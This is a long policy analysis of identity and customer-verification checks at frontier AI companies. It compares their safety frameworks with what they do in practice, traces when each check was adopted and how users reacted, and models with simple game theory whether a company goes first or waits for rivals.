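In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. Two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the existing framework, and no published successor was found. OpenAI did not break a commitment, because it had written only that it "expected" to update the framework.

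### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, as its framework under California's law. The document is also the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU AI Act.

This framework covers smaller disasters than the voluntary one. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety mitigations" that take account of how it distributes the model. The methods it lists for checking whether a model needs more protection include automated detection, human review and investigations. OpenAI mentions screening only its own employees and contractors.

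OpenAI also includes influence operations among these risks and argues that monitoring after release is often the best way to address them. The case of the fake research centre in Latin America supports this, because its operators revealed themselves through their prompts.

The choice of document matters if a company drops a check. If OpenAI stopped asking individual Daybreak applicants for ID, a Californian official could not say it had broken a promise to verify them. The official would have to show that the remaining risk was no longer acceptable by OpenAI's own standards, which is a technical argument about a model that OpenAI understands better than anyone else. The case would be simple if the framework committed OpenAI to identifying everyone who gets weaker cyber safeguards.

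OpenAI has a reasonable argument for leaving such details out. Verification methods change quickly, and a company that wrote a particular ID check into its legal framework might hesitate to replace it with a better one. OpenAI could avoid this problem by promising a result instead of a method, for example that one person cannot open many accounts with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and that the voluntary one covers cases where the company does more than the law requires. Only the voluntary framework mentions KYC.

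### Anthropic's rule for trusted users

Anthropic made a more definite commitment in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which was in force in 2025. The commitment applied to models dangerous enough to need the company's "ASL-3" deployment standard. METR quotes the seven criteria Anthropic had to meet for these models, two of which concern the people who use a model and the companies that host it.

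The first applied when Anthropic considered giving "trusted users" a version with reduced safeguards. Anthropic had to set criteria for when this was appropriate and show that other controls would give the same level of assurance. The controls it could use included "user vetting", secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans. Anthropic's cyber programme of October 2026 combines at least the first four.

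This criterion applied only when Anthropic itself decided to relax the safeguards. It did not require Anthropic to check customers who used Claude with the normal protections, however suspicious they seemed. The passport-and-selfie checks that Anthropic introduced in its chat app in April 2026 therefore went beyond what the criterion required.

The other criterion required Anthropic to document how a model would meet the standard when it ran in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic later decided to verify vetted cloud customers itself, which is one way to meet such a requirement.

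Anthropic replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026, so these criteria show what it had promised before then and should not be read as its current duties. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework" in its announcement of version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls that version a substantial update.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has separate parts for recommendations to the industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's safety work, and reports on the risks of its models. A statement about checking customers would commit Anthropic to different degrees depending on which part it appeared in, and a recommendation to the industry would not commit Anthropic at all.

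Anthropic revised the policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. According to its change log, an April revision allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request an outside review of a risk report and requires the trust to approve the reviewers. If Anthropic argued in a risk report that vetting made a model safe to share, the trust could request an independent review of that argument.

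The log also lists a goal relevant to the monitoring part of KYC, an internal report on how changes to Anthropic's data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic had finished the report by 2 April 2026. By June it required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. The timing suggests that the report influenced this rule, but the log entry predates the rule and does not mention it.

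### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind's commitment is based on a "Critical Capability Level", the point at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches the first such level if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, required a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for any model that reached one of these levels. The safeguards "may include" user verification, account moderation and rewards for people who report flaws, according to a list quoted by METR. An internal governance body had to approve the safety case before Google released the model to outsiders.

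A check covered by this procedure could be harder to drop than one that appears only on a help page. If Google relied on user verification in a safety case and later wanted to remove it, the change would probably count as material and go back to the governance body. But customers might never learn of the change, because the approval happens inside the company.

Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, credits it with a stronger security standard but finds the new governance section thin. It concludes that the framework still depends on internal judgement "with limited external accountability", and notes that this was the only update Google released without a press statement.

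Google DeepMind's version history lists four versions in just under two years, about seven to nine months apart. Anyone relying on the wording therefore has to check it less often than Anthropic's, but can't count on a public announcement when it changes.

### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta

Microsoft's framework mentions "trusted users", but for a different purpose. According to the passage METR quotes, Microsoft may share an advanced model with defined groups first to learn how it performs in use. A group of long-standing customers would serve that purpose even if nobody had checked their identity documents.

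METR's excerpts from the Amazon and xAI frameworks focus on what people ask and how the model responds. Amazon's examples of safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of training data, blocking harmful requests and answers, and protecting models against customers who try to retrain them for harmful uses. xAI identifies the steps an attacker would find hardest and builds safeguards into its models to block help with them. Either framework may include customer checks outside these excerpts.

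Meta's protections for a moderate-risk model depend on the test results and on how it plans to release the model. The release plan affects whether KYC is possible at all, because people can run an open-weight model without an account.

The most explicit know-your-customer promise is still to screen users with high output needs, and it apparently came from NVIDIA. High output is a much better sign of distillation than of someone trying to build a weapon.

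### What the law requires

According to the passages that METR quotes, California's law requires a covered developer to describe how it sets danger thresholds, how it reduces the risks it finds, and how it reviews those measures before release. The developer must also describe how it uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights from theft. The passages leave the choice of risk-reduction measures to the developer, which could include a customer check and would then have to carry it out.

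Measure 5.1 of the EU code similarly commits signatories to "appropriate" safeguards that hold up against people who try to get around them. Signatories must also take the model's "release and distribution strategy" into account, so a developer that sells mostly through resellers could reasonably need different protections from one that knows all its customers. Vetted access is one way to meet the measure.

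This flexibility comes partly from the companies' voluntary frameworks, in which each company picks its own protections. GovAI notes that those frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

There is a good case for letting companies choose whether to require ID checks. A check may add little safety to a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests, and it would exclude people who have no passport or whose documents the software cannot read. A law that required checks for every powerful model would exclude these people even where the benefit was small. But a company can choose badly, or change its policy under commercial pressure, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

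Laws that require checks on users, such as China's real-name rule and Italy's compulsory age check, have little to do with dangerous capabilities. An Italian adult may have to show both a selfie and an ID to use ChatGPT, even to plan a holiday. OpenAI carries out a comparable check on people who want a model with weaker safeguards against hacking, but its framework for California does not promise one.

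The US came closest to legally requiring KYC in the AI industry with its January 2024 proposal on cloud companies. The proposal had not taken effect by March 2025, and it probably would not have covered ordinary chatbot users.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, proposes legislation that would require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. These duties would cover the cloud platforms and resellers between a developer and its customers. They would not replace KYC, because a reseller could secure its systems without knowing who its customers are.

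### How outside reviewers treat customer checks

METR compares the twelve frameworks on nine points, such as whether a company sets danger thresholds and when it would stop a release. Customer vetting falls under the broader point of "deployment mitigations", which METR finds in all twelve. A company can get credit for that point by either filtering answers or vetting users, so the comparison doesn't show which companies have committed to KYC.

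METR's method shows whether a company has written anything down. The 2025 review that gave NVIDIA's policy a zero used a stricter method, which required proof that a safeguard works.

One of OpenAI's examples of how reviewers could measure a safeguard is how successful hired testers are at creating a certain number of accounts without detection, relative to the resources they use.

Suppose testers with $10,000 can open 500 accounts when the company asks only for an email address and a payment card. Each account costs them $20. If an ID check cuts the total to five, each account costs $2,000. A network of 3,500 accounts, the size of Alibaba's at its peak, would then cost $7 million instead of $70,000. Published figures like these would let people compare companies that use different documents and contractors.

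The test measures how well a check stops one person from signing up as many customers, but not whether an approved customer has good intentions. A reviewer would also want to know how many honest applicants the check rejected, since a company could score very well by rejecting nearly everyone.

### Practice against promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now check some customers more thoroughly than the wording of these frameworks required. That is to their credit, but it also means they could withdraw many of the checks without breaking a published safety commitment. The table compares each company's practices with the most relevant wording.

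| Company | Checks in practice | Wording in the safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government ID for some API models and for individuals in Daybreak; business verification for organisations in Daybreak (October–November 2026) | Voluntary framework, April 2025: KYC is an example of a safeguard for High-capability models. Framework for regulators, May 2026: no customer identity check |
| Anthropic | ID for some Claude users; identity or business verification for vetted cyber access (October–November 2026) | Version 2.2, since replaced: user vetting is one possible control when trusted users get reduced safeguards |
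| Google | Background checks on organisations in Fairwind (undated); no published identity requirement found for ordinary Gemini API use (May 2026) | Version 3.0, since replaced: user verification is a possible safeguard once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level |
| Microsoft | Customers who want vetted cyber access to Claude on Microsoft's platform verify with Anthropic (October 2026) | Excerpt quoted in December 2025: early release to trusted users "as appropriate" |
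| Amazon | Claude customers on Bedrock must cooperate if Anthropic asks about their identity and use (undated) | Excerpt quoted in December 2025: safeguards on training data, requests and answers |
| xAI | Customers promise that they legally exist and are not under sanctions; no published identity requirement found (October 2026) | Excerpt quoted in December 2025: safeguards that block critical steps towards serious harm |

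## Who adopted which check first and what followed

OpenAI was the first of the big US developers to ask API customers for a government ID, in April 2025, and the first to open a vetted access programme for security work, in February 2026. Anthropic appears to have been the first of them to publish a general identity check for chat app users, in April 2026. Customers complained each time, but neither company appears to have published figures on how many left.

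### The order of events

| Kind of check | Date | Step | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | April 2025 | OpenAI requires a government ID from organisations that want certain models | Press reports from the same weeks |
| API | By 6 August 2026 | Anthropic adds business verification, without naming ordinary API use | Copy of its help page |
| Chat, age | July 2025 | Google announces age estimates for US accounts, which adults can correct with a selfie or an ID | Company post |
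| Chat, age | November 2025 | ChatGPT users report requests for an ID and a selfie | Users' screenshots |
| Chat, age | 20 January 2026 | OpenAI officially launches age prediction | Company post |
| Chat, identity | 13 April 2026 | Anthropic publishes its page on identity verification | A user's copy of the page |
| Chat, probably age | 17 June 2026 | ChatGPT shows a user a request for an ID and a live selfie | One screenshot |
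| Cyber | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI opens Trusted Access for Cyber, later renamed Daybreak | Company post |
| Cyber | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | Company post |
| Cyber | 14 April 2026 | OpenAI adds tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Company post |
| Cyber | 16 April 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 with the Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic's newsroom, as reported in the press |
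| Cyber | 21 July 2026 | Google announces its pilot | Company post |
| Cyber | 2 September 2026 | Google launches the Fairwind Program | Company post |

The exact day OpenAI introduced its first API check is uncertain. Gülen (2025) wrote on 14 April, in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, that OpenAI had published its support page the week before. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* reproduces the launch text, which begins "Today, we're releasing Verified Organization status", but OpenAI's current page gives no launch date.

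The date of Anthropic's page comes from *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison that someone made on Diffchecker, a public text-comparison site. The older copy is dated 13 April 2026, which fits the press coverage later that week. The Opus 4.7 date comes from VPNCentral's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with stronger coding and new cyber safeguards*, which takes it from Anthropic's newsroom.

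OpenAI also moved first in biology, restricting GPT-Rosalind to selected customers four months before Anthropic announced its first participants. Anthropic was first to restrict customers by ownership, with a September 2025 rule against those that are majority Chinese-owned. OpenAI and Google still have not published an equivalent rule.

### Was Anthropic the first to demand ID?

The Free Press Journal called Anthropic's April 2026 check "a first for major consumer AI chatbots". OpenAI had introduced its API check a year earlier, but that doesn't contradict the claim because API customers are not chatbot users. The claim is still hard to defend without several more qualifications.

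ChatGPT users were already complaining about ID requests in November 2025. PiunikaWeb reported that adults whom the system had mistaken for minors could verify their age by uploading a government ID and taking a selfie through Persona. Nearly five months later, Anthropic also asked users for a government ID and a selfie through Persona, but to verify their identity rather than their age.

OpenAI had an identity check for individuals by February 2026, though only for one model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for users of its coding tool Codex, explains that software looked for suspicious hacking activity and sent risky requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access to the newer GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity on the ChatGPT site. Anthropic's spokespeople later described their company's check similarly, as a way for flagged users to keep their access.

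OpenAI may have had a general identity check earlier. Its help centre page on asking users for a government ID is undated, but OpenAI numbers its help centre articles, and this one has a lower number than the page on organisation verification. OpenAI therefore probably created the page before April 2025, though it could have added the ID rule later.

Anthropic seems to have been the first major US developer to publish a document-and-selfie identity check for its chat app that was not tied to age or to a single model. China's 2023 real-name rule is another problem for any broader claim that Anthropic was first, although a phone number can satisfy that rule and Anthropic's check requires a physical document.

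Wallstreetcn made the opposite claim in June, that OpenAI was at least half a year ahead of Anthropic. It counted OpenAI's age prediction as the start of identity checks on ChatGPT, but overlooked the April page and dated Anthropic's checks from an email to users on 10 June. The gap is less than three months if Anthropic's checks are dated from that page. Wallstreetcn also wrote that OpenAI had launched age prediction without an announcement, but Panzer (2026) reported the launch for Bloomberg the same day in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*.

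### How developers reacted to OpenAI

Many of the complaints in April 2025 came from developers who had tried to verify and got stuck. Others objected to the check itself. One developer on OpenAI's forum argued that it broke an Oregon law on electronically reading driving licences, under which a person can claim at least $1,000. The argument looks weak, because the text the developer quoted lets a business read a licence to identify someone who isn't paying in cash. But the law also bans the business from storing what it reads, so it could matter if a court decided that photographing a licence counts as electronically reading it.

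A developer building a start-up alone had a more practical worry, that OpenAI might one day cut off the account and leave customers stranded. The developer's response was to "make sure I have alternatives to openAI". The developer did not say they were leaving, so OpenAI may have kept the account but lost some of its future business, which would not show up as a cancellation.

By August 2025, a user who had passed the document check was also considering other providers. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, the self-described "top-tier user" wrote that the contractor had confirmed their licence, but OpenAI had still refused them access, given no reason and allowed no second attempt.

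In October 2025, a user called retube gave the clearest statement of an intention to leave, in *Tell HN*, a thread on the programmers' site Hacker News, though the ID check was only one of several reasons. The user had bought API credit before learning about the check and could not get a refund. They planned to cancel ChatGPT Plus, dispute the card payment and move to DeepSeek. In later edits they added that DeepSeek seemed much cheaper and that GPT-4o still worked without verification.

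Some developers may have kept using OpenAI's models without completing the check. Another participant in the thread, Deathmax, wrote that several services that route requests to many models had not enforced the rule after GPT-5 came out. Customers of those services didn't need their own OpenAI key, and so didn't need to verify. If that was right, OpenAI was still paid for their use without verifying who they were. A developer had reported in the April forum thread, though, that requests through one such service, OpenRouter, failed too.

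### How users reacted to Anthropic

TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some Claude users worried about what would happen to their data. In June, commenters under the ChatGPT screenshot compared the check to opening a bank account, and one proposed switching to local models immediately.

Anthropic did not soften its published rule after the complaints. The April and June versions that Diffchecker compares have the same triggers, accepted documents and data promises. The only substantive change is an instruction for banned users to log in to their account before they appeal.

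Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected, according to The Next Web. Anthropic may have felt less pressure because, by its own account, it was asking only a small number of people for ID. Most Claude users could dislike the policy without ever having to decide whether to show one.

### Angry posts and lost customers

These posts show that some people were angry and what they planned to do, but not how many customers left. retube's thread had 196 points, Hacker News's measure of support. If each point represented one cancelled $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $47,000 a year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April 2025 that some 800 million people used its systems, according to Biometric Update. But API spending varies greatly between customers, so one large company that left quietly could have cost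 OpenAI more than everyone in the thread.

OpenAI could use its own records to measure how much spending it lost because of the check. In 2025, its rule on o3 was stricter for unverified customers in the three lower usage tiers than for those in the top two. If the check drove people away, spending should have fallen more in the lower tiers, compared with the trend before April. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison.

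OpenAI's later decisions give only a rough indication of whether verification drove away many valuable customers. The company still had the check in October 2026 and had tightened the limit to one account or organisation per person, which would be an odd choice if it had. But its release notes for the GPT-6 models listed no verification requirement. OpenAI may have decided that restricting its main models was not worthwhile, or it may have stopped listing the requirement.

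Anthropic's cancellation figures for June would be hard to interpret even if it released them. Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the government ordered it to suspend foreigners' access. A customer who cancelled that month might have been angry about the privacy policy or about losing the model they had just signed up for.

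### Telling the explanations apart

A company that adopts a check after a rival may be copying the rival. It may also have built a model dangerous enough to need the check, or be responding to abuse or government pressure.

If a developer copied a rival's check, its own should come soon after and look similar, with no new model or incident to explain it. A check prompted by a model's dangerous capability should arrive with that model and mainly cover that capability. One prompted by abuse should focus on suspicious accounts, and one prompted by a government should follow a law, an order or at least a request. Internal plans would be the best evidence, particularly if they showed that staff had proposed the check before the rival announced its own.

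OpenAI had no obvious rival to copy when it introduced its ID check for API access. It said the check was meant to "mitigate unsafe AI use" after some developers deliberately broke the rules, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models*.

Age checks are the clearest case of outside pressure. In a report on ChatGPT's age prediction, Panzer writes that OpenAI had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025, and that the EU launch would come later because of regional requirements. Huxiu reports that the EU expects companies to check age by technical means. OpenAI acted after Google, but both companies had legal reasons to act regardless of what the other did.

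### Why Anthropic began checking Claude users

Abuse is the best-supported explanation for Anthropic's checks. The company had published evidence of 24,000 fraudulent accounts two months earlier, and its spokesperson said in April that the checks applied where activity pointed to fraud or abuse.

The dates also suggest that the identity check is connected with hacking capabilities. On 7 April, Anthropic announced an "upcoming Cyber Verification Program" for security professionals in a footnote to *Project Glasswing* (2026). It published the identity page on 13 April and opened the programme on 16 April. The page lists "certain capabilities" among the triggers for a check, and Anthropic's current instructions for the programme send applicants to the same page. Anthropic may therefore have built the check partly to vet security researchers, although the April page does not mention them.

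The evidence for copying is weaker. Anthropic's check closely resembles OpenAI's, but two customers of the same contractor would probably end up with similar checks anyway. The timing doesn't fit copying well either. A participant in retube's thread recalled predictions from early 2025 that other developers would soon follow OpenAI, and complained that neither Google nor Anthropic had done so by October.

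The June order on foreign access came too late to have caused the April check. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the US government by then, since talks over military and intelligence use of its models had failed earlier in the year, according to DW. But we found no published evidence that the government had asked Anthropic to identify chat users.

Wallstreetcn and Huxiu suggest a further motive. Once an AI system can book flights or edit files for someone, it matters legally who gave the instruction. Wallstreetcn says Anthropic raised this point in its June email. If this were the main reason, the check would probably appear when a user switched on those features, but Anthropic has not named any feature that triggers it.

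### Why OpenAI and Anthropic restricted hacking abilities

OpenAI's February programme has the best-documented link to a model's capability level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Ten months earlier, OpenAI's safety framework had listed identity checks as a possible safeguard for such models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was acting as a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack.

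OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also gives a practical reason for an identity check, which is that safeguards could then interrupt honest security work less often. OpenAI hoped very few people would need the check, and planned to judge most requests individually instead of restricting whole accounts.

Anthropic also cited its model's capability as the reason for Glasswing, and it published more evidence. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so Anthropic must have been arranging access within a month or so of OpenAI's launch. Unlike OpenAI, which invited anyone to verify, Anthropic chose its partners. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model with US officials, but did not say they had asked for the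 restrictions.

The Cyber Verification Program looks more like OpenAI's February scheme, and Opus 4.7's capability alone does not explain it. The model was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had experimented with reducing that ability in training, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Anthropic was using Opus 4.7 to test new safeguards before a wider release of Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* presents the programme as the route for organisations whose work might trigger those safeguards. Anthropic could have got the idea from OpenAI, but it would have needed some exception for security professionals in any case.

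OpenAI's next step looks more like a response to a rival. One week after Glasswing, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It did not name Anthropic, but the sentence reads like a criticism of a scheme with hand-picked partners.

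However, OpenAI had already offered invitation-only access to more permissive models in February, and unless it worked extremely fast, it must have started training GPT-5.4-Cyber before Glasswing became public. Competition more likely affected the timing and wording of the announcement than the decision to build the programme. The date training began would help settle this.

### Why Google followed

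Google had more opportunity than anyone else to copy a rival's vetted access scheme. It was a Glasswing launch partner, so it had been a customer of such a scheme for more than three months before it announced its own pilot.

Popa and Flynn attributed the limited release of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to the "dual-use nature of this technology", and the model's record supports that explanation. Within two hours, it found flaws that would let an attacker run code on Google's own systems. It then wrote a completely reliable exploit that got past standard defences.

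Another of Google's results makes the restriction look less necessary. In a test on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the restricted model found 55 confirmed flaws, and the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did not need special approval, found 47. The gap may be larger for the public, because Google ran some of its tests without safety guardrails, and the ordinary model might refuse such work when they are on. Popa and Flynn did not write that a model had reached one of the Critical Capability Levels in Google's safety framework, and neither did Flynn when announcing Fairwind in September.

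Flynn put governments first among the priority partners but did not mention a request from any of them. That leaves capability and competition as explanations, and the public evidence does not clearly favor either. A dated test result that triggered the restriction under Google's framework would make the capability explanation much stronger.

Google does not appear to have adopted an identity check for ordinary API access. The Gemini API's billing guide still listed no identity requirement more than a year after OpenAI began asking organisations for ID. A developer who objected to OpenAI's check could switch to Gemini with a payment card.

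## Why a company would go first or wait

Before a company adds a check, it has to guess what its rivals will do, because customers are more likely to leave if a rival offers a similar model without one. If each company waits for the others, they may never adopt a check that would benefit them all.

### A two-company example

In the example below, two similar AI companies are each deciding whether to verify their customers. The numbers are invented.

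Verification brings a company a benefit, b, for example by reducing abuse, and costs 2 to run. A company that verifies alone also loses customers worth 8. Half of that value goes to the rival, and the rest disappears because some people stop using either service. If both companies verify, customers have little reason to switch, so each company loses only 1. The company's payoffs are:

| | The rival verifies | The rival does not verify |
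|---|---|---|
| The company verifies | b − 3 | b − 10 |
| The company does not verify | 4 | 0 |

If the rival doesn't verify, the company gains from verifying only if b is more than 10. If the rival does verify, the company could earn 4 by not verifying and taking the rival's unhappy customers. Verifying is then better only if b − 3 is more than 4, so b must be more than 7. Both companies are better off if both verify than if neither does, provided b is more than 3.

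| Value of b | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | Neither verifies, and neither would gain if both did |
| 3 to 7 | Neither verifies, although both would gain if both did |
| 7 to 10 | Each verifies only if it expects the other to |
| Above 10 | Each verifies whatever the other does |

When b is 5, each company would earn 2 if both verified, but either could then earn 4 by dropping the check. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to verify would collapse unless someone enforced it.

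If b is 8, an agreement would hold, because each company earns 5 by verifying and only 4 by dropping out. Getting started is difficult because a company that verifies alone loses 2. If the rival verifies with probability p, verifying earns b − 10 + 7p on average and not verifying earns 4p, so verifying earns more if p is more than (10 − b)/3. The company therefore has to think its rival is more than two-thirds likely to verify if b is 8, or more than one-third likely if b is 9.

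Real companies can also respond to each other's choices. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and b is 8. A company that goes first loses 2 a month until its rival follows, and then earns 5 a month. Over a year it gains overall if the rival follows within about eight and a half months. The rival has a reason to follow quickly because it earns more by verifying than by not verifying. If b were 5, the rival would rather keep its 4 a month, and going first would be a mistake.

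The two companies may also value the check differently. If b is 12 for one and 6 for the other, the company with the higher value verifies alone and earns 2, while its rival takes some of its customers and earns 4. Neither has a reason to switch, so a check can stay at one company for years without spreading or disappearing.

### Why a check that unlocks a model may spread faster

The loss of 8 applies when the company requires a check for something customers already use. If it instead offers a new model to customers who verify and everyone else keeps their current access, fewer people have a reason to leave. Suppose a company that acts alone loses customers worth only 2, half of which go to the rival. Its payoff is then b − 4, so it goes first if b is above 4 instead of 10. A company with a b of 5, which would never verify in the original example, would now verify without waiting for the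 rival.

The benefit may also be larger, because the company can sell a model it would otherwise hold back. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level hacking abilities to everyone, and that as far as it knew no other developer had either. Vetting let it offer those abilities to some customers in the meantime.

This advantage shrinks if a rival sells an equally good model without the check. In 2025, developers could unlock o3 by passing OpenAI's API check, but those who objected could try the best models from Anthropic or Google instead. A check on a model with no close substitute should drive away far fewer customers.

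The order of adoption broadly fits. Anthropic and Google both announced restricted access for security work within six months of OpenAI. OpenAI's API check spread much more slowly, and neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published a similar one for ordinary API use.

Anthropic's identity check for Claude users is harder to explain this way, since its spokespeople described it as a check on flagged accounts and not as a way to unlock anything. But checking a few suspicious accounts drives away few customers, and the company may be glad to lose some of them. Age checks spread quickly, even though they inconvenience everyone whose age the software misjudges, because a company that did nothing risked fines and lawsuits.

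This only weakly supports the model. Three companies are a small sample, and their models all became much better at hacking during the same months, which alone could explain the timing of the cyber programmes. Nobody outside the companies can measure b, so an outsider could pick values that fit almost any order of events. Figures on how many customers left after each check would be a much better test.

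### What the example leaves out

The benefit b includes only what the company gains. Suppose b is 5 and one company's check would spare outsiders harm worth 7. If the company acts alone, it loses 5, its rival gains 4 and outsiders gain 7. That is a net gain of 6, before counting the trouble to customers, but the company has no financial reason to act. If the dangerous customers simply move to the rival, most of the gain to outsiders disappears.

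A developer itself bears the harm when others copy its models, which gives it a stronger reason to act. US authorities estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. A company that makes copying harder may push copiers towards its rivals. Some of a rival's new customers could then be networks of fraudulent accounts, which would give the rival more to gain from verifying its customers.

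A company may also verify its users' identities to stay on good terms with a government, or to keep selling when the government restricts access. If Anthropic had known which of its users were foreign nationals in June 2026, it might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans during the Commerce Department's 18-day order. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

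Some customers may prefer a supplier that vets who it sells to. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, suggests that companies known for safety can earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and job applicants. It adds that acting early can prepare a company for regulation and give it more say over the rules. The trust premium would be greatest with banks, hospitals and governments, which often have to justify their choice of supplier.

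In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, dated 3 September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to bring in vetted customers through subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services. This shows that a company can vet customers and still grow. The sum does not measure how much vetted customers are worth in sales, though, because OpenAI may have committed it partly to improve security or its public image.

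Google differs from its two rivals in that many businesses already have a Google Cloud contract, a billing record and sometimes an account team that knows them. Google can learn something about these customers without a new check, which lowers its running cost but also means it would learn less from adding one. This may be why it vets organisations for Fairwind and does not appear to require ID for ordinary Gemini API use. This explanation is less convincing for a new developer who has given Google only a payment card.

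### Safety frameworks that take rivals into account

Some companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit language of this kind in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The reasoning is based on "marginal risk", the amount of risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Compared with a world in which anyone can already use a rival's equally dangerous model, removing a safeguard may seem to add little risk.

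Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable protection. It sets itself several conditions, which Williams and colleagues quote in full. OpenAI must:

- rigorously confirm that this has happened
- judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
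- publicly acknowledge the change
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

A clause in OpenAI's framework would let the company simplify the vetting for a hacking model if a rival sold an equally capable one to anyone, but OpenAI's vetting would still have to be stricter than the rival's. The clause may change in the new version of the framework that OpenAI was preparing in August.

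Google DeepMind gives itself more discretion in version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and protections of other public models. If similarly capable models have few protections, it writes, the risk added by its own release "is likely low". That passage does not require Google to disclose that it relied on this argument or to keep stronger protections than its least protected rival.

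Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government authorities. By October 2024, it had widened the clause to cover any case in which another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, argues that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

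Anthropic's July 2026 policy separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. As part of its own plan, Anthropic says it will maintain protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards", the closest current counterpart to Anthropic's old rule on vetting trusted users. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protections stay equally strong, so the plan does not guarantee any particular ID check.

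In an appendix to the same policy, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's results if it has strong evidence that the competitor has a significantly better way to reduce one of Anthropic's priority risks, and if it could adopt that method at similar or lower cost. Such a promise could help when each company will verify customers only if the other does, because it makes going first less risky. But to rely on it, a rival would have to show that its customer checks reduce catastrophic risk, and companies publish very little evidence of this.

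### How these clauses could weaken customer checks

In the two-company example, a clause about rivals makes b, the benefit of verification, depend on what the other company does. Suppose b is 11 if the rival also verifies but only 8 if the rival doesn't, because attackers can go to the rival and the company has an accepted reason to relax. The company would have gone first with a fixed benefit of 11, but now it would lose 2 by acting alone, so it waits. If the rival verifies, the company still does too, because it ends up with 8 by verifying instead of 4 by not verifying.

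The clauses are reasonable if dangerous customers would get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues doubt that this often holds for misuse. Attackers may not know which model has the weakest protection, or may find it hard to switch. For example, a person who already uses ChatGPT every day might try an attack there but never set up an unfamiliar model. Attackers may also get more out of two models with different strengths than out of either alone.

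A company also has to judge its rival's safeguards from outside. An employee can easily open an account to see whether the rival asks for ID, but it is much harder to find out how the rival monitors accounts afterwards or how many applicants it turns away. A company could remove its ID check because a rival has none, without knowing that the rival catches the same people by reading their requests.

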